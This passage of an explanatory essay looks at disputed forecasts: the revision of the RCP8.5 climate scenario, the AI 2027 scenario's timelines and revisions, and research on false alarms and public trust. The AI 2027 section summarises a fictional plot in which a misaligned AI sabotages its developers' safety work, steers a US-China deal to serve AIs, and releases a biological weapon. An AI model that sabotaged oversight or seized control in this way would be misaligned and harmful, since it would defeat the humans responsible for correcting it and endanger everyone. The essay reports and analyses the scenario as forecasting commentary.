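RCP8.5 gives 4.9°C by the same method. This is higher than the IPCC's 4.3°C because it is for the single year 2100 and comes from a newer model. The Medium scenario assumes that the policies in force in 2025 continue. In the High scenario, governments abandon climate policies, countries turn inward and the price of clean technology falls more slowly.

Scientists also dropped the most hopeful pathways. SSP1-1.9, the predecessor of the new Very low scenario, assumed that emissions would fall steeply from 2020, but they did not. In the new scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C in mid-century and then falls, which requires removing hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Van Vuuren told Harvey that losing the lowest pathways left the world in a much worse situation than 15 years earlier.

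In the High scenario, warming continues after 2100 and reaches roughly the old RCP8.5 level by about 2150, so some of the old danger is only delayed. The 3.3°C is a median, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that global temperature could still easily pass 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate or carbon feedbacks are stronger. For the first time, most models will calculate those feedbacks as they run, so scientists no longer need an exaggerated emissions scenario to represent them.

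The old argument about coal also partly remains. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that even the High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than companies could extract at today's prices with today's technology. They consider it plausible because it uses much less than the estimated total in the ground.

### An executive order and a presidential post

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science" that gave RCP8.5 as an example of misleading use of scientific information by the previous administration. The order described the scenario as a worst case that assumed more coal than estimates of recoverable reserves, and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Those statements were accurate, and critics within climate science had made them first. But the order objected to agencies using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario,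 and "higher" is a fair description of RCP8.5. The national assessment's claim that emissions were tracking RCP8.5 would have been a better example of misleading use.

On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social network and claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He also accused Democrats of using climate activism to scare Americans. The New York Post's editorial board claimed that the IPCC had "quietly discarded" its warnings and that they had been overblown from the start, according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* (2026), a report by the liberal watchdog Media Matters. National Review's editors also attacked climate alarmism, but acknowledged that the committee's explanation could count in favour of climate policy.

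The committee met in June 2023, sent drafts to scientists and other users for comment in 2023 and 2024, and put the paper through public review from January 2025. It had not admitted that a forecast was wrong, because it had not made one.

On 20 May the IPCC replied that people had wrongly attributed the paper to it. It said, correctly, that it does not run models or own any scenarios, and that it would assess the new set in its next report, like other research. Some of the confusion came from friendly sources, including Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, which had written of the IPCC's likely elimination of RCP8.5. Still, the IPCC had put the scenario in the charts of two major reports, where most readers had met it. Its reply did not address the more reasonable question of whether it had made clear how unlikely the scenario was.

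So far, the revision has affected climate modelling more than engineering. Climate centres began running the new scenarios in 2026, and the IPCC plans to finish its next set of reports by late 2029. In the previous round, researchers could start studying local effects only after the models had finished, years after the scenarios were ready. City planners who want detailed projections of rainfall or heat will therefore keep encountering the 8.5 scenarios for some time. People building something to last fifty years can reasonably plan for a lower maximum than before, but they have less reason to if it must last until 2150, because the High scenario reaches similar temperatures by then.

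### Wrong, misused or overtaken

Trump's claim that RCP8.5 was wrong treats it as a forecast. The scenario described a world without climate policy, but many governments adopted policies, and no later measurement can show what would have happened without them. Its assumptions can still be criticised, and the best evidence against them is the research on coal and the difficulty modellers had in 2017 in reaching a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre again. In the scenario's favour, global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in the decade before it came out, and clean energy was expensive at the time.

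Specialists who agree that RCP8.5 is implausible today still disagree about whether it was plausible in 2011. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not an implausible future in 2010. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, wrote that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, though a doubling was possible. They disagree about how much coal the world would have burned if solar panels had stayed expensive, which nobody can observe.

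The evidence that scientists misused the scenario is much stronger. It consists of published papers, the national assessment, and statements by the people who built RCP8.5 that it was never the likely outcome. Van Vuuren called the business-as-usual label incorrect. Hausfather blames a breakdown in communication between energy and climate modellers, which fits the record without assuming dishonesty. It is a weaker defence of the scientists' competence, because the correct description had been in print since 2011. Scientists did find and publicise the error years before the White House took it up.

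How much did policy contribute to making RCP8.5 implausible? Hausfather and colleagues estimated this by changing the point of comparison. RCP8.5 led to about 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than the new Medium scenario, for which their preliminary figure was 2.8°C. But most no-policy scenarios were milder than RCP8.5, and the average in the IPCC's database led to about 3.5°C. Real progress was therefore about

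3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7

degrees, roughly two-fifths of the gap. The remaining degree disappeared because scientists stopped using an extreme starting point. Official projections from before the 2015 Paris climate agreement support the 3.5. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C at the time, and Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows government policies, expected 3.6°C.

The estimate could be off in either direction. Modellers built many of the database's scenarios after clean energy had become cheaper, so the average may be too low and the progress larger than estimated. If Ritchie and Dowlatabadi are right that the whole literature overestimated coal, the average is too high and there has been less progress. The 0.7 also combines the effects of policy and technology. German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment helped make solar panels cheap, so some of the technology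 is itself a result of policy, but nobody knows how much would have happened without it. Like the programmers who repaired the millennium bug, governments cannot point to the harm they prevented. The preparedness paradox is harder to escape here because there is no planet without climate action to compare with ours.

Neither Harvey nor McSweeney and colleagues report a survey showing that the episode reduced public trust in climate science, though both describe the political reaction in detail. The attacks show that RCP8.5 gave opponents a useful argument, but many came from outlets that had disputed climate science for years. To measure the effect on trust, researchers would need polls from before and after May 2026 that asked people whether they had heard of the scenario. They would also need to separate the effect of the scientists' mistake from that of a president telling his supporters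 about it.

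## The AI 2027 scenario

RCP8.5's creators never thought it the likely outcome, but other scientists presented it as one. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about artificial intelligence that they did call their best guess. In its better-known ending, an AI kills nearly everyone. Nine months later newspapers reported that the lead author had pushed back his forecast date for the end of the world, and ten months after that the same authors announced that 2027 looked right after all.

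Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated several developments, including American limits on chip exports to China. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in a RAND forecasting contest, Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on computing hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They published as the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit.

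### The story and its two endings

The story starts in mid-2025 with AI agents that do odd jobs unreliably but are already useful to programmers. An invented American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI's help. Chinese spies steal one of its best models early in 2027. Each AI then helps build a better one, until a system called Agent-4 does research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend.

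Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the system, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. By December OpenBrain has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Robots build factories that make more robots, the United States and China sign a peace deal that their misaligned AIs have arranged to benefit themselves, and in 2030 the AI releases a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

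Lifland explained why the scenario has two endings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also wanted to work out what success would require, but they could not write a realistic story in which governments slowed down long enough to be sure of controlling the technology. The happier ending therefore depends on a pause of a few months being enough.

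### Best guess or worst case

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a scenario. British planners make their worst cases severe on purpose, but Lifland and his colleagues tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as when the technology would arrive, whether it would be misaligned and how governments would respond. The introduction gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. Readers who called the scenario a prediction were therefore not making the mistake that newspapers made about swine flu.

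It was still a forecast that its authors expected to be wrong in most of its details. Suppose a story has ten independent turning points and the writer picks an outcome with a 70 per cent chance at each. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.7^10 = 0.028

or about 3 per cent. The swine flu planners reached an improbable total by combining pessimistic numbers. A storyteller can reach one by combining likely events, if there are enough of them. Lifland gave the AI's particular goals as an example, since the team thought the ones they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance but could not write the story without choosing some.

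The mass killing that most headlines mentioned was also only about as likely as not, even if everything else in the race ending happened. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone at under 50 per cent, and recalled that many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources.

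*Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly. In the story, the leap from a good research assistant to an AI that outdoes all humans takes about a year, but a note warns that it could go up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

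### The likeliest year and the middle year

Much of the later confusion came from two ways of summarising a forecast. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the event has happened. An invented forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, shows how far apart they can be:

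| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031 | 7% | 61% |
| 2032 | 6% | 67% |
| Later or never | 33% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while thinking there is an 84 per cent chance that it will arrive in some other year. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster rules out that year and scales up the probabilities of the remaining years, which moves the mode to 2028 and the median to 2031. To a critic this looks like changing the prediction to avoid being wrong, although the only new information is that AGI did not arrive in 2027.

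The gap exists because AGI can arrive only a little sooner than expected but could arrive much later. In August 2026 Lifland estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would take over nearly all of a company's programming by June 2027, a 50 per cent chance by January 2030, and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070.

Stories also leave out delays. Soon after publication, a reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together put off the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage in which AI improves itself. The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen. If each shock had a 30 per cent chance, none would belong in a story of the likeliest events, yet the chance of at least one would be

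1 − 0.7^3 = 0.66

or 66 per cent. Lifland thinks in hindsight that the story probably contained too few strange events.

When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for two years, but he had moved it to 2028 in February 2025, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander told his blog's readers this under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", explaining that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland later confirmed that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

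### Visitors, bets and a curve that reached infinity

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists, recommended the story on the site's front page as a "scenario-type prediction". Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Some sympathetic readers predicted a backlash if 2027 came and went without superhuman AI. The authors asked sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 that no AI would meet their definition of a superhuman programmer by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 the scenario would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. He stood to lose $800 or win $100, which makes sense only for someone at least 89 per cent sure of winning.

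The early critics mostly attacked the speed of the story. Steve Newman noted that AI 2027 estimated superintelligence would take about a century of ordinary research but roughly a year with AI doing the work, a speed-up he put at 250 times. The slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed, so if even 5 per cent of the work can't be hurried, the whole can never run more than 20 times faster. The project endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that an AI better than the best human researchers could do every task they do, so no work would be left at human speed, and that the serious bottleneck would be the computing power needed for experiments. His reply gave the disagreement a better focus but didn't settle it, because nobody knew how far cleverer experiments could make up for a shortage of chips.

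The most damaging criticism concerned the mathematics. One of the team's two forecasting methods relied on time horizons, the length of coding task that an AI can complete reliably, as measured by how long the task takes a person. The team started from 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In one version of the method, each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then

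4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a programmer named Peter Johnson changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still the middle of 2026.

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long critique of the same model. Titotal found little evidence for that curve, and objected that the team had treated the crucial 10 per cent as certain while allowing for uncertainty in less important numbers. Titotal also suspected that the scenario had spread because it combined a gripping story with impressive-looking research, which gave the date more authority than the model deserved.

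The authors admitted to Johnson that they had built the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said they had meant it for recent AI systems. They said they had relied more on their other method, which estimated how long AI would need to get from passing coding tests to doing real work. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led him to adjust the model, but that the critique was too dismissive of forecasting exercises in general. In July he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The model's flaws remove one reason to believe the date, though they don't show that it is wrong.

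### The headlines of January 2026

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030". Readers complained that the title still gave a year its lead author no longer expected, and one suggested renaming the story "If AI was 2027". The team disliked the idea because they had explained their uncertainty from the start and thought a new name would take a lot of effort just to repeat it, though one of them admitted they might have to change it. On 22 November they instead added a paragraph to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

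The AI 2027 team released a new forecasting model at the end of December, and press coverage followed within days. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens with the claim that a leading expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek ran *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) under the words "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End".

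AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in the press coverage. The *Guardian*, Inc and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the team was once confident of 2027. Several outlets had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes a forecast seem to slip even when nobody has changed their mind. In the invented table above, this comparison would show a delay of three years. Four outlets had also attributed the figures on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, though the site labelled them as Lifland's, and Lifland has always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo.

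These mistakes roughly tripled the size of the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years, from 2028 to December 2030. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reported a move of seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Voss wrote it in October 2026, nine months after the correction, and by then Kokotajlo's forecasts had long since moved earlier.

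Inc's headline that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" contained an error that the authors did not list. In the story, humanity survives 2027 in both endings and dies in 2030 in the race ending.

The authors did not deny the delay, though. Lifland's median had moved back by about four years since publication, to January 2035. Earlier changes had been much larger, with Kokotajlo's median falling from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

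### Marking their own predictions

The AI 2027 team wrote that by "sticking our necks out" they had made it possible to judge later who was right. Few of the planners behind the other famous scenarios had given the public anything it could check. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

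AI 2027's detailed predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that AI systems would solve 85 per cent of the problems in a standard test of software repair by mid-2025, up from 72 per cent, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's value on the private market reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

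What does 65 per cent of the pace mean for the date? The story's takeoff, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the speed, those become

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 and 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51

months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power to slow, and so put it somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

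A single percentage for the whole scenario depends on how the graders average. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. They also reported averages over individual predictions, a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but thought this method worse. By July newer data had raised their preferred estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August a new evaluation gave 70 to 90 per cent.

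The team's results for time horizons bear on titotal's critique. Progress in 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had shown the public, which they had drawn incorrectly. The close match with the model is only weak evidence for the disputed acceleration, because the first three doublings take 12.2 months with acceleration and 13.5 months without it. One year of noisy measurements is hardly enough to distinguish the two curves, which diverge sharply only later.

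The authors graded their own forecast, which is a reason for caution even though they chose the less flattering average. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), an outside observer who writes about careers and AI, called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the previous 18 months. His overall figure came from the authors, so it was not an independent assessment, but he added his own comparison. The scenario put its leading company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd found that expert forecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while *AI 2027* had expected faster progress but was off by a smaller margin.

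### Back to 2027

The forecasts had begun to shorten before Todd wrote. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project counts programming as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The team now estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from five and a half. A new Claude model also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon automated programming required.

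By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had Kokotajlo's median for automated programming at November 2027. The largest change came three months later, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Treating 80 per cent of a doubling as a power gives nearly the same figure:

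2^0.8 = 1.74

They calculated that, on this measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary was likely to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work much.

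The forecasters' August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November, and they published that figure alongside the new forecast. An event with a 4 per cent chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one such miss does not prove that the model was bad. But this miss came after the faulty curve of 2025, and it concerned the quantity the model was built to predict. The forecasters' general expectation that AI would soon speed up its own research was more accurate than either of the models they built to predict when this would happen.

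Being ahead on one measure does not mean the whole scenario is ahead. METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. At the low end, 80 per cent of the acceleration would give a pace only about 1.2 times the old one.

### How much the title was to blame

The authors called *AI 2027* a prediction, so readers were right to take it for one, but they overestimated the authors' confidence. Readers who concluded that the authors were sure of the date missed the sentence about "one of many possible futures", several boxes on uncertainty and, in some cases, the date on which the killing happens in the scenario. Journalists who attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo missed a label beside the graph.

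The authors were equally to blame for the confusion between mode and median. They acknowledged in January that they had not reported their medians "very prominently". For the first seven months, the main page showed 2027 in its title and month-by-month headings, but readers had to look elsewhere to learn that no author's median was that early. Calling the story a "best guess" added to the confusion, because most people would take that to mean the date the guesser considers about as likely to be too early as too late.

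The format also encouraged overconfidence because a single future told month by month, with a panel of figures giving OpenBrain's power supply to the nearest gigawatt, looks much more precise than a probability table. The authors knew this but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. They were frustrated by vague claims about the future and wanted a story specific enough for critics to identify the sentence where it first went wrong. They offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

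Lifland said the name made people focus on the arrival date more than the team had expected. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, and some were annoyed to learn that it was nobody's median forecast. But he also thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly. Supporters doubted that a title without the year would have drawn as much attention. They may be right, but nobody tested an undated version on the public, and the subject, the authors' reputations and Alexander's prose would have drawn some readers anyway.

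A year in a title also sets a deadline that the text cannot easily move. Kokotajlo revised his median repeatedly in posts, but the name stayed the same, so every revision away from 2027 looked like a retreat and the revision back towards it looked like a vindication. The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. That year is a target, since the group wants the world to delay superintelligence until then, but anyone who reads it as a forecast, as they read 2027, will think that the group has postponed its prediction by thirteen years.

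### Credibility before and after November 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, treated the slower forecasts as settling the matter. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. That was a fair description of Kokotajlo's median at the time. But by ruling out 2027, Marcus made a far more confident forecast than Kokotajlo and his co-authors ever had, since they had given that year a substantial but less than even chance.

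Marcus also complained that such stories are "practically marketing materials" for companies that raise money on the promise of imminent AGI. The complaint has some force as a point about effects, since a government afraid of losing a race may well spend more on racing. It is weaker as a charge about motives, because Kokotajlo left OpenAI after a public quarrel and the story has an AI company nearly destroying the world. One member of the team had a possible conflict of interest, having worked for an investment firm with an early stake in Anthropic. Alexander disclosed this in his launch post, where he cited it as evidence of forecasting skill. These questions of motive and effect don't help readers judge whether the date is right.

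After the January headlines, the group still had an audience among people who follow policy. In July, Axios ran an exclusive preview of *AI 2040* and introduced the group as the people whose earlier essay the vice president had read. No survey seems to have measured the wider public's opinion of the group before and after the headlines.

After the November update, press coverage changed direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the military news site Defense One that, according to experts, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". With "may", the headline was about as cautious as most January headlines, which had used words such as "possible" and "could".

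Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who had long taken short timelines seriously, gave a more careful response in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of an AI fully taking over research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility, the mistake readers had made in April 2025. He also thought that the authors and others should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, given what the companies were already saying, but he wrote, "Past predictive failures are not what is important."

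That is sound advice for someone deciding what to do next year, but a reader who can't check the arguments has to rely mostly on the authors' record. That record is better on honesty than on modelling. The authors published their medians going back years, credited the critics who found their errors, graded their own predictions and volunteered that their latest model had failed. A group mainly interested in looking right would have done little of this. Their models have needed large repairs twice in 18 months, which is a good reason to treat their exact dates, including the new ones, as rough.

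In January critics mocked the AI 2027 scenario as dead, and in November supporters thought it vindicated. Both were reacting to a revised forecast, since 2027 had not begun. A quiet 2027 would be weak evidence against what the authors believed in April 2025, when they thought a quiet year more likely than not. It would be much stronger evidence against their November forecast, in which they called the arrival of an AI researcher that year likely.

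That forecast holds only if nobody substantially slows the work, and its authors are asking for a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments agree to slow down, 2027 could pass without superhuman AI. That would be as poor a test of the authors' judgement as Britain's negotiated exit from the European Union was of the Bank of England's no-deal scenarios.

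## What studies find about false alarms and trust

Nobody seems to have measured public trust before and after most of these episodes, from the millennium bug to AI 2027. Most evidence on how people react when a danger does not appear comes from Americans who live with tornado and hurricane warnings. Researchers have also run experiments about icy roads, pandemic models and government statistics, and a few recent studies concern warnings about AI.

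### Tornado and hurricane warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the national ratio at 74 per cent over five years. Many forecasters fear that frequent false alarms will lead the public to stop responding to warnings.

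The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter looked for this effect in casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. Trainor and colleagues, who reviewed the research, summarise the pair's estimate as a 29 to 40 per cent greater likelihood of casualties in areas with high ratios.

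That effect is large, but the evidence for it is indirect, as Simmons and Sutter acknowledged. Casualty records don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as how many people live in mobile homes, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But Trainor and colleagues describe research by Ripberger and colleagues that linked missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, to lower trust in the weather service. The research also linked lower trust to what people said they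 would do in a future tornado.

Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done in a real one. Between 2008 and 2010 they chose 17 places soon after a tornado or a warning, telephoned households at random within about a month, and completed 804 interviews. They then compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over roughly three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to do anything, and especially less likely to take shelter. On the researchers' estimate, a ratio ten percentage points higher multiplies the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by

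e^(−0.049 × 10) = 0.61

If 50 out of 100 people would shelter in one county, only about 38 would shelter in the second.

The people the researchers interviewed seemed to have little idea how often warnings were false alarms. Asked how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although in most of their areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. After the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, and those perceptions did not predict whether residents took precautions.

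The term "false alarm" causes some of this confusion. About 41 per cent of those interviewed defined it as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35 per cent thought it meant a warning without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7 per cent thought it meant siren tests and malfunctions. Nobody tells residents afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, so a family that spends half an hour in the basement may never learn whether a tornado touched down ten miles away.

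This was the first survey to link false-alarm ratios directly to what people did, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about its results. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried gave an interview. They called only landlines, and 31 per cent of the people they reached were over 65, compared with 13 per cent of the local population. All 804 people lived in just 17 places, so other differences between those places could have produced the pattern. The false-alarm ratio also mattered less than some household circumstances. Having no family emergency plan reduced the odds of taking any precaution by about as much as a 38-point rise in the ratio.

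A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people protected themselves. Residents again thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms. Like Trainor and colleagues, the researchers relied on what people reported about themselves.

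Dow (1998) described a study with Susan Cutter of how people responded to repeated evacuation orders in 1996, when Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolinas. They found no sign that a false alarm made people less likely to leave the next time, even though evacuating is a much greater burden on a family than sitting in a basement. Two storms in one season can't show how a tenth unnecessary evacuation would affect people. When a hurricane turns away, people can also usually see on television that it hit somewhere else, which shows them that the danger was real.

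The field studies suggest that false alarms have a modest effect on behaviour in some places and none in others. They find more consistently that people who have heard many warnings don't know what share of them were false.

### Salting the roads

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked 354 participants to protect a town's roads from ice. Before each imaginary night, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to spread salt, then chose whether to pay for salt or risk a freeze. Some groups received more false alarms than others, and false alarms made participants moderately less willing to follow the advice.

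Adding a probability to the forecast made people more likely to trust the warnings and follow them, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). An example suggests why. Suppose salt costs $1,000 and ice on untreated roads costs $6,000. On a night with a 25 per cent chance of freezing, leaving the roads alone costs on average

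0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500

dollars, so the town should pay for the salt. Three times out of four the night will turn out mild. A manager who hears only "salt the roads" sees an adviser who is wrong three times out of four, which is about the record of American tornado warnings. A manager who also hears "25 per cent" can see that the adviser was right to recommend the salt and right about the odds.

The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can reduce compliance, because the researchers assigned the false-alarm rates. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect outside the laboratory, because participants made a whole winter's decisions in quick succession, got immediate feedback after each, and did not have to drive on the roads.

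### Criticism and reversals during COVID-19

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, who teach government at Cornell University, ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020 to learn how politicians and journalists affected support for COVID-19 models. Cornell titled its 2020 account of the research *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*, but the results were more complicated than that.

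Dramatic messages about the dangers of ignoring COVID-19 models immediately increased support for using them to guide policy by 21 per cent. The researchers' example of this style was an *Atlantic* article that called Georgia's early reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Most of the increase came from people who knew less about science. Messages that admitted uncertainty were less persuasive.

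In *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, Dolan (2020) reports that people who read about scientists reversing their projections trusted science less. When participants read a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models, support for using them fell by 13 per cent, and support for science in general also fell. Criticism from Republicans had almost no such effect, and made Democrats slightly more supportive of the models. The researchers think Republican attacks changed little because people expected them.

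Kreps and Kriner concluded that catastrophic messages rally people in the short term but may reduce trust in scientists later, when new data contradict the messages. Both claims have some support, but nobody followed the same people from the frightening message to the data that contradicted it. The researchers questioned people immediately after showing them a message. Their long-term prediction combines the results of separate experiments and assumes that people would remember the original message and blame whoever sent it.

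The result about critics fits some of the earlier cases. Supporters of Brexit attacked the Bank of England's no-deal scenarios and President Trump attacked RCP8.5, and the public could have expected both attacks. The Cornell experiments suggest that a scenario is damaged more by criticism from people who usually agree with its author, such as the climate scientists who criticised the use of RCP8.5. That inference is a stretch, because the experiments concerned American governors in one unusual spring. If scientists withheld such criticism to protect their colleagues, the public would be left with the wrong idea.

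One British survey suggests that people keep their views of scientists and governments separate. *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* covered the use of models during the pandemic and drew one group of respondents from an online panel and another from social media. Most respondents reported moderate trust in the government on public health, both before and after the pandemic. Some said they trusted the scientific evidence rather than the government. People remember their earlier opinions badly, so their trust may have changed more than they reported.

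### Admitting uncertainty

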